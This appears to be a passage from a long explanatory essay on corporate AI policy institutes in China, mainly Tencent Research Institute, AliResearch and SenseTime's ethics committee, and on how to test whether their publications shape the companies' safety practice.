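# In-house policy institutes at AI companies and their effect on safety practice

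## What an in-house policy institute is and how its influence can be tested

An in-house policy institute is a unit within a company that publishes research or positions on public questions. The company staffs it, pays for it and names it as its own. In artificial intelligence (AI), those questions include how developers should test a model before release, what a chatbot may say to a child, and what governments should require. Tencent, Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii in China, Naver in South Korea, and Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States have each set up such a unit or a similar one.

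Much of what these units publish concerns safety norms, meaning shared expectations about what a developer should or shouldn't do to prevent harm from its AI. The same companies also make product decisions about whether to release, delay, restrict, change, sell or withdraw systems. It is hard to tell whether the publications affect these decisions, because a company can publish the same papers whether or not it listens to its institute.

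Companies employed policy researchers long before AI. *Think Tank Development Experience and Implications of Japan's Nomura Research Institute* (Huang and Chen, 2025) traces Japan's first modern corporate think tank to a research department that the financial firm Nomura & Co. opened in 1906. The department became a separate company in 1965. It now earns 6.7% of its revenue from consulting and nearly all the rest from IT services, so a research unit can end up doing mostly other work.

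### Where the boundaries lie

Scholars of think tanks disagree about whether a company's own unit counts as one. McGann (2019), in *2018 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report*, sorted think tanks by affiliation into seven categories, one of which covers for-profit and company-affiliated bodies. The stricter directory criteria in On Think Tanks' *How have we defined which organisations to include?* require an independent identity and formal registration in a country, and a team on a company's payroll will often have neither. Huang and Chen prefer to judge a body by whether it offers its findings to society at large, regardless of who owns it. By that standard, a unit whose reports only executives read is a strategy department rather than a think tank. Tsinghua University describes the policy research units of Chinese internet giants as "think tanks" that make strategy for their own enterprises,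 a description that puts them near the boundary between the two.

Four other bodies look similar to an in-house policy institute from outside. One is a lobbying office, which asks particular officials for a particular outcome, such as an amendment to a bill, whereas an institute publishes for anyone to read and may never mention a bill.

An independent think tank may take a company's money, but its own directors hire the staff and choose the topics. The company can do little to influence the think tank except stop paying. Independence comes in degrees, though. McGann calls an organization "quasi independent" if one donor or interest group supplies most of its money and has significant influence over its operations.

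An ethics committee with review powers examines a proposed product or sale and can send it back. It has blocking power, the formal authority to stop or change a product before or after release, which institutes usually lack. A technical safety team works on the systems themselves. Its engineers build safeguards and measure what one model does, while an institute's staff write about what developers in general should do.

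Real bodies combine these roles. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) lists published principles, in-house ethicists, ethics councils, staff training and sponsored research institutes as parts of one corporate effort. Combining roles makes it harder to tell which one deserves credit for a result. If the same ten people write papers and can veto launches, and a launch is delayed, the delay may be due entirely to the veto, not the papers.

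### How norms travel

Norms can move inward, from public debate into product teams, or outward, from the company to regulators and competitors. Companies in other industries have long spread norms outward. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) observes that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society as rules. Car makers, for instance, try to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car and the court rules on when a manufacturer is liable. An AI company's institute can do something similar by publishing a template for safety testing. If a regulator adopts the template, other companies must follow a procedure that the company already uses. This may well be good for safety, but it doesn't require the company itself to change anything.

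People usually measure a policy institute's success with outside audiences, which is poor evidence of its influence inside the company. *Assessing think tank influence in the context of social media* (Wang and Shen, 2025) reviewed methods for assessing how think tanks reach policymakers and the public. A paper can do very well with both audiences without reaching anyone who ships a product.

An institute can influence its own company most directly by advising executives. Its staff follow the outside debate and brief a chief executive or a head of product, who then changes a plan. People outside the company don't see this happen, and an executive may later credit an adviser with a decision the executive would have made anyway.

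Influence through written rules takes longer but leaves more of a record. For example, a position paper on voice cloning might become an internal policy, which lawyers then turn into a launch checklist item that someone must sign off before an engineer can ship. Content can be lost at each step, so that "meaningful consent" in the paper becomes a box the user ticks. The effect also depends heavily on who can grant exceptions and how often they do.

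An in-house policy institute can influence safety practice through test results. Its researchers define a harm precisely enough to measure, and a red team (people who attack or stress-test a system to find what harm it could do) measures it. If the result exceeds a set limit, managers delay the release or add a safeguard. Some companies combine rules and tests in a frontier safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards. The institute often contributes by choosing what to measure. That choice can be decisive, but it can also be trivial if the tests measure harms the product was unlikely to cause.

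Staff carry norms with them when they change teams, and the best account of this comes from banking. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary environmental and social standard for banks that finance large projects. Several people they interviewed called the standard a Trojan horse. Banks hired sustainability specialists to administer it, and the specialists then pressed for changes well beyond it, sometimes working with outside campaigners. Colleagues who cared mainly about profit resisted.

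The last route is embarrassment, which depends on a journalist, customer or employee noticing that the product differs from the published position and asking why. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, give the example of the oil company BP, whose slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired spoofs and increased the pressure on it to phase out fossil fuels. Employees can be the harshest critics. In *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter examined when staff at an award-winning cosmetics company came to see the gap between its words and actions as hypocrisy. An embarrassed company can fix the product, but it can also use publication review, its internal approval of what its researchers may publish, to release fewer awkward papers.

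### Why an institute may change nothing

Meyer and Rowan offer an explanation for why a company would fund an institute and then ignore it. Organisations, they argued, adopt departments, programmes and policies because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. The resulting legitimacy brings money, trust and a better chance of survival, whether or not the new department improves the work. For example, safety departments and No Smoking signs protect an organisation from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rules. Economists' forecasts reassure investors even if no one reads or believes them, and managers can cite them after a failure to show that they acted prudently.

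Such structures would get in the way of the work if everyone took them literally. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations therefore loosen the connection between the structures and the work, which is called decoupling. They state goals vaguely, leave the details to professionals, and make inspection ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that do this to minimise outside evaluation. They called the good faith on which such organisations run "in no way fraudulent", and they took no position on whether the arrangement is bad for society overall.

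*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what an organisation says it does and what it does, as when a company announces that it will test every model for a certain hazard, then releases one untested. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what an organisation does and the result it claims to seek, as when the company runs every test it promised but the tests have little effect on whether anyone is harmed. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was more common and more consequential. They also argued that it makes internal structures more complicated, keeps organisations in endless reform, and diverts resources from core goals. An AI developer could therefore adopt every recommendation its institute makes and be no safer.

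Ethics washing means publishing principles or research mainly to improve a company's reputation or to head off regulation. It is a narrower charge than decoupling because it includes a motive. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits the term to a remark at a Cambridge conference in May 2018, and criticizes policymakers for treating ethics as the soft alternative to law. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) extends the charge to company funding of academic research and conferences. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes ethics becoming a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint.

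Outsiders can often see a gap between an institute's papers and its parent company's products, but they can seldom see the motive behind it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled what they did from what they said in different ways and for different reasons. Some did so deliberately, while in others the gap emerged from uncoordinated local responses. A contradiction between an institute's paper and its parent's product is therefore evidence of decoupling, but calling it ethics washing requires further evidence of motive. The opposite error, which Bietti (2020) calls "ethics bashing" in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, is to dismiss ethical work altogether because companies have misused the word "ethics".

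### The case that words bind

Some scholars think decoupling rarely lasts. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that a difference between what a company says about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what it does can stimulate improvement. Haack and colleagues gave an example, the Equator Principles, a standard for banks. In its early years, banks mostly presented the standard as a success because it was spreading fast. Campaigners replied that banks could easily sign it and then evade it, and interviewees described some of the methods, such as inventing milder risk categories so that a project escaped the toughest one. Between 2007 and 2010, the banks' documents increasingly took up the campaigners' themes of implementation, transparency and enforcement.

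Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment. A bank that has publicly promised to do something, and has partly admitted falling short, finds it hard to back out, so its commitment gradually grows. Banks that had refused to sign said they worried that the principles might get out of control, which suggests they did not see signing as an empty gesture.

Still, the evidence is mostly about what companies say. Haack and colleagues conceded that they had no direct evidence of change inside individual banks and could not tell whether the criticism caused the shift in the banks' language. In interviews with corporate responsibility staff that Emerald Publishing summarised, one executive called public statements a "commitment device", but this claim also calls for caution because the executive was assessing their own work.

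The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling survives partly because outsiders, too, prefer not to inspect, whereas campaigners kept inspecting the banks for years. Precision also matters. Christensen and colleagues contrast a pledge to be carbon neutral by 2030, which anyone can check, with a statement that sustainability remains integral to a company's values, which commits the company to almost nothing specific. So a public position should bind a company most when it is exact and hostile outsiders are checking whether the company follows it.

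### Five questions for any case

A test of an institute's influence has to rely mainly on public evidence and apply the same standards to admired and unpopular companies. Five questions make up most of the test.

1. **Was the position specific and public?** "Children deserve protection" is compatible with any product. "No companion chatbot for users under 16" is not.

2. **Did the product decision follow it?** The decision should come later and should match in content. Timing alone can mislead, because companies also publish principles that describe what they are already doing. A paper that appears a week before a launch probably reports a decision made months earlier.

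3. **Did the decision cost the company anything?** Lost sales, a late release or an angry customer all count. A restriction that costs nothing is one the company might have adopted with no institute at all.

4. **Is there evidence besides the company's own account?** Court records, regulators' findings, former employees' testimony and outside tests of the product can all serve. A company has every reason to say that its institute matters.

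5. **Could law, press, customers or competitors explain the decision instead?** If a rival with no institute made the same change in the same month, the institute probably explains little.

The answers do not add up to a score, since a convincing rival explanation under the fifth question can undo four good answers before it. Wagner's own six criteria for serious ethics work, which include outside participation, independent oversight and transparent decisions, instead assess how well a company has designed that work. A badly designed institute might still stop more dangerous products than a well-designed one.

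### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a chatbot. In January its institute publishes a paper urging age checks on all chatbots. In March a regulator drafts a rule that would require them. In June the company adds age checks.

The position was specific and public, the decision came after it and matched it, and the institute was not copying the published draft. These facts do not establish that the institute caused the change. The company may have acted because of the draft rule. Or the institute's staff may have heard in December that a rule was coming and published first to look far-sighted. Perhaps a newspaper investigation the previous autumn prompted the institute, the regulator and the product team to act at the same time. It is also possible that the institute's January paper persuaded the regulator, which then forced the company to change. In that case, the institute did influence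 the company, through the outward route.

Some made-up numbers show how much the draft rule spoils the evidence. Say an observer starts out 30% confident that this institute influences products. With a rule on the way, the company would very likely add checks in either case: 95% likely if the institute has influence, 85% if it has none. After seeing the checks, the observer's confidence should be

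(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) ≈ 0.32.

The probability that the institute is influential has barely changed. If there were no regulator, and the checks were 60% likely with an influential institute and 10% likely without one, the same calculation would give 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 72%. The company does the same thing in both cases, but its action is much evidence of the institute's influence only when there is no regulator.

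Better evidence would separate the explanations. If the draft rule covers one country and the company adds checks everywhere, the rule alone does not explain the decision. The design of the checks is another clue. If the January paper recommends estimating age from behaviour and the regulator's draft requires identity documents, whichever the product more closely resembles probably had more influence. Engineering records could show that work began in February and cited the paper, or that it began the previous October, in which case the institute was describing a plan already under way. If competitors without institutes all added checks in June, the regulator is the more likely cause.

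If June instead passes with no age checks, the result is easier to interpret. The paper failed to bring about the change it recommended, even though a regulator was pressing for the same thing. The one obvious other explanation is that the engineers need until September, which is a good reason to decide in advance how long to wait before checking the result.

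## Tencent Research Institute and AliResearch in China

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, builds the Hunyuan large language models. It also runs an in-house policy institute, Tencent Research Institute, which writes about law, the digital economy and the social effects of technology. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, has a similar institute called AliResearch. Tencent's institute had an unusual success in 2022, when a term its researchers had promoted became the name of a national regulation. The institute's effect on Tencent's own products is much less clear.

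### Where the institute sits in the company

Leon Guo, a senior vice president of Tencent, led the formation of the institute and chairs it. He has also overseen public policy, legal affairs, public relations and other departments since September 2007, according to his HKUST biography, *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)*. The institute's dean, Jason Si, has a doctorate in law and worked at the internet companies NetEase and Xunlei before joining Tencent.

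Si has combined the deanship with jobs that involve protecting the company's interests. FOSI's *Jason Si* lists him as vice general legal counsel, and Stanford Law School's *Digital Economy Best Practices Conference 2019* (2019) lists him as director of public policy. By July 2026 he was a Tencent vice president in charge of its policy research, according to CUHK's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). The same people have therefore run both policy research and lobbying at Tencent, although the two functions are nominally separate.

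The people who build and red-team Tencent's models don't report to Si. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI, answers to the company's president and to the head of its engineering group, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Zhuque Lab, which was founded in 2019 and is part of Tencent's security department, does the red-teaming. On its *About Us* page, the lab says it developed an open-source tool for stress-testing AI systems and helped Google, Microsoft and Nvidia fix vulnerabilities. If Si's researchers want a model changed, they have to persuade these people.

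The institute compiles an index of China's digital economy, edits a journal, *Internet Frontiers*, and has published dozens of long reports. Si also holds posts at several universities and supervises students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, so he meets officials and their advisers as a scholar as well as an executive. (The name can mislead. Tencent once gave it to a technical laboratory under its chief architect, with more than 100 million yuan to develop core technology.)

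### A regulator that asks companies for help

China's main regulator of online content is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It has a lot of power but limited AI expertise, so it consults widely. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that a single regulation may involve more than a hundred outside experts from universities, think tanks and industry. Some give general comments, and others draft parts of the text.

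Companies take part in technical groups too. In early 2019, the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies, universities and state bodies, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with the big platforms and asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes. The alliance also turned draft requirements for news recommendation into a certificate that companies could earn. The certificate did not give companies full legal protection, but Sheehan notes that it helped them sell to government buyers.

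The Tencent Research Institute writes for officials who can punish its parent company and also buy from it. Tencent has plenty to sell them. Speaking at a Shanghai conference in July 2020, Si (2020) described Tencent software that recognised the number plates of cars from Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, and identified residents who were not wearing masks. He also promoted the company's blueprint for future cities and mentioned that the premier had visited a Tencent data centre two days earlier.

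The punishments can be severe. In December 2016, the founder of ByteDance said in an interview that his news app, Toutiao, didn't need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, rebutted him within weeks and attacked the app repeatedly in 2017. In April 2018, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app. The government did not issue its binding regulation on recommendation algorithms until 2021.

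This sequence weakens one test of an institute's influence. Elsewhere, if a company changes a product before any rule is drafted, that is decent evidence that it wasn't just obeying the state. In China, companies can get a warning from a newspaper editorial years before the rule, so a sensible company changes its product early.

### ARCC, a set of principles in search of a rule

In 2018 Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman and chief executive, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Si translated the four words so that their initials spelled ARCC, pronounced "ark", and worked out what each should mean. Tencent Research Institute's website compares the principles to Noah's Ark. The chief executive therefore had the idea and his policy staff added the name and the detail, which is not how one would expect an institute to influence its company.

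In Si's version, "available" covers wide access and fair treatment, including unbiased data. "Reliable" covers testing, security and privacy. "Comprehensible" means that a company should explain an AI system's decisions where appropriate, though it need not reveal all its technology, and that people should be able to challenge those decisions. "Controllable" means that humans stay in charge, that benefits substantially outweigh risks, and that any future AI at or above human level serves humanity. Si also suggests algorithmic audits and ethics boards as tools.

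It includes nothing that Tencent promises not to do. The only instruction under "application boundary" is to define the boundary of AI application, and no boundary is given. Two years later the institute presented the principles again in a set of slides, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), with the same instruction and still no boundary. The wording differs in several places. For example, the website calls for "political security", while the slides, which are on the wiki of an international open-source foundation, have "social" in its place. That may be tact towards a foreign audience, or just a different translation.

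Si did not present the principles as sufficient on their own. The institute's page describes a range of rules that runs from ethics, the lightest, through technical standards and regulation to criminal law.

EOS, the team at the fund manager Federated Hermes that presses companies to change their conduct, met Tencent in January 2019 and asked it to disclose how it handled AI ethics. In May it recommended that Tencent adopt its own principles for the ethical use of AI. Ma had proposed four principles, known as ARCC, the year before, so EOS either had missed them or didn't consider them company policy.

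Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023) covers the next four years. In 2021 Tencent published a report on explainable AI, which the case study describes as the first of its kind in China. In 2023 Tencent issued an AI Data Security Management Policy that applies to all its businesses and is guided by the four ARCC principles. This is the best evidence that ARCC was incorporated into an internal rule. However, the requirements that Federated Hermes mentions are to minimise the data collected, sort it into categories and comply with the law. China had passed a comprehensive privacy law by then, and Tencent had told the investors that it was prepared to comply with it, so the policy's requirements may have come from that law rather than from ARCC.

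The case study also comes from interested parties, since EOS was describing the results of its own work and Tencent checked the facts. It does include some failures. Tencent had not published the regular figures on government requests for user data that EOS had asked for, and it scored poorly with Ranking Digital Rights, a group that compares how well technology companies respect users' rights.

ARCC has since become less prominent, and Tencent's five current Responsible AI Principles do not use the acronym. They refer to "safety red lines" for developing and using AI but do not define them. Tencent says the principles are based on a different slogan, which the institute also helped make famous.

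### Tech for Good

The institute began its "Tech for Good" programme in 2017. Si started the project, according to CUHK. Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* describes the programme's work as an annual forum, surveys, studies of how technology affects users, and an award for good examples. Under the programme's definition, a company should spread the benefits of new technology as widely as possible and take responsibility for preventing misuse of its products. The page quotes Tony Zhang, a Tencent co-founder, calling Tech for Good a "product ability", which suggests that he wanted it to guide product design as well as public statements.

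Tech for Good became part of Tencent's identity. An older World Economic Forum profile describes the company's mission as improving the quality of life "through internet value-added services". Tencent's *About Us* page now states that its guiding principle is to use technology for good, and its AI principles describe Tech for Good as the corporate mission. A research programme that gives its parent company a new mission has clearly influenced the top executives, but product teams are harder to influence because they can call almost any product good.

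The Tech for Good slogan can be applied to products that Tencent has other reasons to build. In 2020, Tencent's image-recognition laboratory, Youtu, launched a service that screens online content for material harmful to minors. *腾讯优图联合腾讯天御发布面向未成年人的内容安全审核解决方案* (2020), an article on the Chinese news site 环球网, presented it as the company's latest Tech for Good measure. According to the article, the system caught more than 96% of plainly pornographic images. For images such as child nudity and livestreams by minors, it caught just under 80%, using age 14 as the dividing line. The service may well protect children, but Tencent also offers it to other platforms, more than 1,500 of which already used its moderation tools, so the company had a good reason to build it whatever its mission was.

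Limits on children's gaming are a more serious test, because they reduce Tencent's sales and the time people spend on its games. Tencent introduced some in 2017, the year the programme began, but state media were attacking its most popular game that summer. In August 2021 state media attacked again, when the newspaper *Economic Information Daily* called online games "spiritual opium". Tencent announced tighter limits for minors the same day. At the end of that month the government restricted under-18s throughout China to one hour of online play a day, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The rule applied to every game company, whether or not it had a policy institute.

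Tech for Good might have made Tencent's managers quicker to accept the limits, or led them to choose stricter ones than required. Showing this would require internal records from before the newspaper attacks, or a limit stricter than the state wanted. The timing alone suggests that the press and the government prompted the limits.

### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound made with AI, often to put one person's face or voice on another. Deepfakes became a public controversy in China in February 2019, when an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. That November the CAC banned the use of deep learning to create or spread fake news and required conspicuous labels on false video and audio.

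Tencent had a lot to lose from a wider crackdown because its streaming services, film studio and games can all use artificial faces and voices. In a May 2020 report on AI-generated content, its institute argued that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The researchers acknowledged the danger of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but maintained that the technology would not erode truth in society and asked governments not to rush into regulation. Sheehan considers the report well researched and the new term fairer, as well as convenient for Tencent.

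On 10 July 2020, Tencent followed this with its first general white paper on AI, *腾讯人工智能白皮书* (2020). Si signed the preface as dean of the institute and launched the paper himself, so the institute clearly had a leading part in it. Chapters on speech technology and computer vision suggest that Tencent's engineers contributed too. Two of its key findings are that entertainment and digital content had become the main field for deep synthesis, and that virtual humans were popular in the market. Its chapter on rules advises lawmakers to consider international competition and the technology's economic value, and to allow trials first.

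Foreign readers noticed the tone. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* quoted the paper's description of deepfakes as "highly creative and groundbreaking" and its advice that regulators should "be prudent". *Deepfakes for Good*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the paper's examples, including film doubles for dead actors, virtual fitting rooms and artificial voices for people who have lost theirs to disease. It also noted that the paper accepted the need for regulation against abuse, and that Tencent had a vested interest. That interest was evident in the company's own announcement, which introduced the white paper together with four new AI platforms, including one for entertainment and one for broadcasters (Tencent, 2020).

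The institute used its term again three days after the launch, when it published the article *AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典,一文解读趋势、前景与治理* (2020). In the headline, it wrote that "AI deep synthesis" had entered China's Civil Code for the first time. The relevant provision, in Sheehan's translation, bans violating a person's rights over their likeness by "using information technology fabrication".

The Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation in December 2020, but the draft the CAC published in January 2022 used "deep synthesis" in its title. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the institute's report, so the report, or people repeating it, very probably brought it into use. How it got into the draft is unknown. Tencent's government relations staff may have asked for it, or officials may have picked it up from other experts.

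The new name came with a much wider scope. Regulators had mainly been thinking about face swaps, but the institute had described many kinds of AI-generated media because it wanted to show how useful the technology was. The regulation covers generated or edited text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired by contributing to a broader, if milder, regulation, though he says officials may have planned a broad one anyway.

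The final rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers have to put a digital watermark in everything they generate or edit, and add a visible label if the content could mislead the public. They must review what users type in and what the system produces. If a tool edits a face or voice, the provider has to remind the user to get the person's consent, and must carry out or commission a security assessment.

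Three months later Tencent Cloud was selling digital copies of people. Each copy cost $145, required three minutes of video and 100 spoken sentences, and took 24 hours to make, according to a report in *The Register* reproduced in Slashdot's *Tencent Cloud Announces Deepfakes-As-a-Service For $145*. TechSpot's *China's Tencent now offers a $145 deepfake creation service* reported that the manager responsible wanted a fully automated "factory" for digital humans. The OECD's register of AI incidents listed the launch as a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm, in *Tencent Launches Deepfake Digital Clone Service in China* (2023). Tencent was still selling digital humans in November 2025, when it updated its *Pricing Guide*.

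None of this contradicts what the institute had published. It had asked the government, not Tencent, to hold back, and it had named virtual humans as a promising market. The institute also wrote a report on the digital-human industry with Tencent Cloud's AI unit and a third partner, after interviews with dozens of companies. In the introduction, the institute and its partners raise the problem of people's rights over their own image, then ask whether it might be better to wait and see.

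Tencent's products are therefore consistent with the institute's papers, so the charge of decoupling fails. But they are probably consistent because the papers followed the business plan, and the restrictions on the service came from the state. If the institute's broad definition did widen the regulation, its researchers had a real influence on safety practice by helping to bring more of Tencent's products under safety rules, though they almost certainly didn't intend to.

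### Safety reports, Hunyuan and vulnerable users

The institute worked more closely with Tencent's engineers on large language models. In January 2024 it published a report on the safety and ethics of large models, with Tencent's Hunyuan team and Zhuque Lab among the co-authors, according to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024). Groups from Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities also took part. The report covers ways to protect a model's source code and development environment and to align models with human values, according to Anderson's *Tencent Report* (2024).

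Joint authorship gives the institute a chance to influence safety practice, since the people who could act on the advice helped write it. It also makes the report hard to interpret, because the Hunyuan team may simply have described its existing safeguards.

The Tencent report may have had some influence outside the company. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, noted that a Chinese state think tank had cited the same list of ten language model vulnerabilities as the Tencent report. But an international security organisation compiled the list and it is publicly available, so the think tank may have found it independently.

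Si has also advocated for Hunyuan. In *Development trends of large models and Tencent's independent innovation practice* (2024), published in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he used the model as his main example and credited Tencent with technical breakthroughs. Readers might reasonably discount what his institute says about Hunyuan's safety.

In 2025, researchers at the Tencent Research Institute and the University of Science and Technology Beijing tested leading Chinese and American models on questions that matter to China's 69 million "left-behind children", whose parents have moved to the cities for work. All of the models, including Tencent's Hunyuan, did poorly on subjects such as sex education. Cryptopolitan's *Tencent calls to improve AI chatbots for vulnerable groups* (January 2026) reported the result, along with a call from Lu Shiyu, a senior researcher at the institute,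 for technology companies to work together on better training data.

The institute included Tencent's own model, Hunyuan, in the test and reported its results, which suggests that it does not exist only to flatter its parent. Since 2024, Lu's team has also been building data sets for training models to serve vulnerable people, including one that draws on thousands of questions and answers from older respondents. Lu said that the next step was to work with "major developers that serve many users". Tencent is itself one of these, with more users than almost any other developer, so the obvious place to begin would be Hunyuan and the company's own assistant, Yuanbao.

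Tencent had other priorities in its announcements that month. On 25 January, a week after the article about Lu's call, it announced a 1-billion-yuan Chinese New Year giveaway through Yuanbao. Ma spoke to employees at around the same time. According to Zheng (2026), in *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone*, he conceded that WeChat was adding AI rather slowly, and said Tencent wanted to let users decide when and where it was active and to balance their needs against privacy and security. Zheng does not report him mentioning the institute or vulnerable users.

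The slow pace may have hurt Tencent, but it fits both the "controllable" in ARCC and the company's commercial interests. Ma criticised a rival's phone assistant for recording users' screens and uploading the images, a practice that would let another company's AI operate WeChat from outside.

The institute has continued to work on the subject. *AI走进家庭，怎样让帮助更可靠* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the institute held an event in October 2026 on how families use AI, with guests from education, research on ageing and technology ethics. Testing the current versions of Hunyuan and Yuanbao on the 2025 questions would be a better measure of progress. If the two have improved more than competing models, and a release note mentions Lu's data, the institute could fairly claim credit for a safer product.

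### AliResearch and Alibaba's other safety bodies

AliResearch dates from 2007 and became known for studying online commerce, particularly the "Taobao villages" where many rural households sell through Alibaba's shopping site. Its papers on governance grew out of that work, so they tend to approach technology through markets and platforms. In 2022 Alibaba set up a separate technology ethics committee with outside advisers, and China's national ethics review measures later made such committees compulsory for some AI work. If the committee can block a product, it is better placed than AliResearch to affect one. A record of the products it changed or stopped would help show whether it has that power.

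Much of Alibaba's technical work on model safety comes from outside AliResearch. The company's cloud division worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and more than thirty organisations on *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), a report on the safety of large models. The report sets out a framework for protecting the models and discusses how they can help with cybersecurity.

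Alibaba's Future Lab also worked with CAICT on *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of how accurately language models answer short factual questions about safety. The paper starts from the premise that a model can't be safe if its knowledge is wrong or incomplete. Such a test could influence Qwen more directly than a position paper, because engineers can run it on each new version and compare scores, but the credit would then belong to Future Lab rather than AliResearch.

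### The 2024 safety commitments

In practice, CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In December 2024, the alliance published the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, and Tencent and Alibaba were among the first 17 companies to sign. Its six parts cover safety teams, model testing, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier risks.

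Several of these are more exact than anything in ARCC. Each company has to name a leader responsible for AI safety and have red teams test its models before it releases or updates them. It also has to tell the public about its models' limitations and share its findings on new risks, such as those from AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. An outsider could check at least some of this by asking who the leader is or looking for test results when a new Hunyuan or Qwen model comes out.

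The signatures are weak evidence of either institute's influence. Baidu, Huawei and the state-owned carrier China Mobile signed the same text, and a Chinese technology company cannot easily decline an invitation from a body so close to the industry ministry. The commitments contain no penalties. They also let each company define its own "realistic safety risk baselines", so a developer can fulfil that commitment by choosing a baseline its models already meet.

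## SenseTime and Megvii: ethics review at Chinese facial-recognition firms

SenseTime and Megvii both grew by selling face-recognition software, with Chinese police forces among their customers. Each set up an ethics committee as well as a research institute, so on paper both had a way to stop a product, which Tencent Research Institute lacks. SenseTime has explained in detail how its committee would stop a product, but evidence that either committee has ever stopped one is much harder to find.

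### SenseTime's institute and committee

SenseTime's in-house policy institute is the Intelligence Industry Research Institute. In January 2020 the company also set up an AI Ethics and Governance Committee. SenseTime's web page *AI Ethics and Governance* describes the committee as the main body responsible for ethics, with the job of advancing ethics reviews across the product lines.

The institute and the committee publish together. Hu Zhengkun, who directs SenseTime's research on AI ethics and governance, and Tian Feng, the institute's dean, wrote the company's white paper *AI Governance for Balanced Development* (2022), which served as the committee's annual report. Tian presented the paper at a Shanghai conference, according to SenseTime (2022), and the institute's head of technology policy and ethics research spoke on a panel there. The institute co-produced the committee's 2023 report,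 on large models, with a research centre that SenseTime had helped to found at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

The 2022 paper credits the institute as the source of its chart of criteria for grading a product's ethical risk, which suggests that the institute did more than write. If Tian's staff devised those criteria, they had more say over products than most policy researchers get, but the credit may only mean that they drew the chart.

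In 2022 the committee had four internal and two external members. The white paper has no membership list, but it identifies the chair, Zhang Wang, and another member, Yang Fan, both SenseTime vice presidents. According to SenseTime, the external members were academics. The board or any two internal members can nominate an external member, so the company's executives hold a majority and can also help choose the external members.

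The committee has a working group beneath it. A chart in SenseTime's sustainability report for 2025 shows ethics reviewers in this group alongside staff from industry research, public relations and the business divisions. The reviewers may well need the business staff to tell them what a product does, but it is less obvious why they need public relations staff.

### The risk grades, and a camera that goes through them

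SenseTime grades each product by its effect on product safety, individual rights, fair competition, public security and the environment. The definitions below come from the 2022 white paper, and the controls come from the sustainability report for 2025.

| Grade | Which products it covers | What SenseTime requires |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Products with no machine learning or AI function | No ethics review |
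| E1 | Products with no obvious effect on the five areas | Mainly self-checks |
| E2 | Products with an indirect or potentially important effect | A dedicated assessment |
| E3 | Products that directly affect one of the areas | Strict review at every stage |
| E4 | Products that depart from SenseTime's principles or break the law | Prohibition |

SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance Handbook 2025*, dated December 2025, includes a flowchart of the company's ethics review. Suppose a product team wants to sell a street camera that recognises faces and lets police search the footage by age, clothing and ethnicity.

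At the proposal stage, the team opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a self-check list about the design. The ethics staff then assign a grade. The camera is at least E3, because recognising faces in a street directly affects individual rights and public security. It is less clear whether the ethnicity search makes it E4. SenseTime's principles require the company to protect human rights and apply technology without prejudice, which would be reason enough to prohibit the search. But a reviewer under pressure could reply that the search is legal, that the police asked for it, and that it is unbiased because it recognises every ethnic group equally well. The Chinese wording of the E4 definition doesn't make clear whether a product has to violate both the principles and the law or only one of them.

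If the ethics staff rate the design E4, the team must abandon or change it. If the team removes the ethnicity search, for example, and the camera's rating drops to E3, the ethics staff send back a list of points that the team must address during development.

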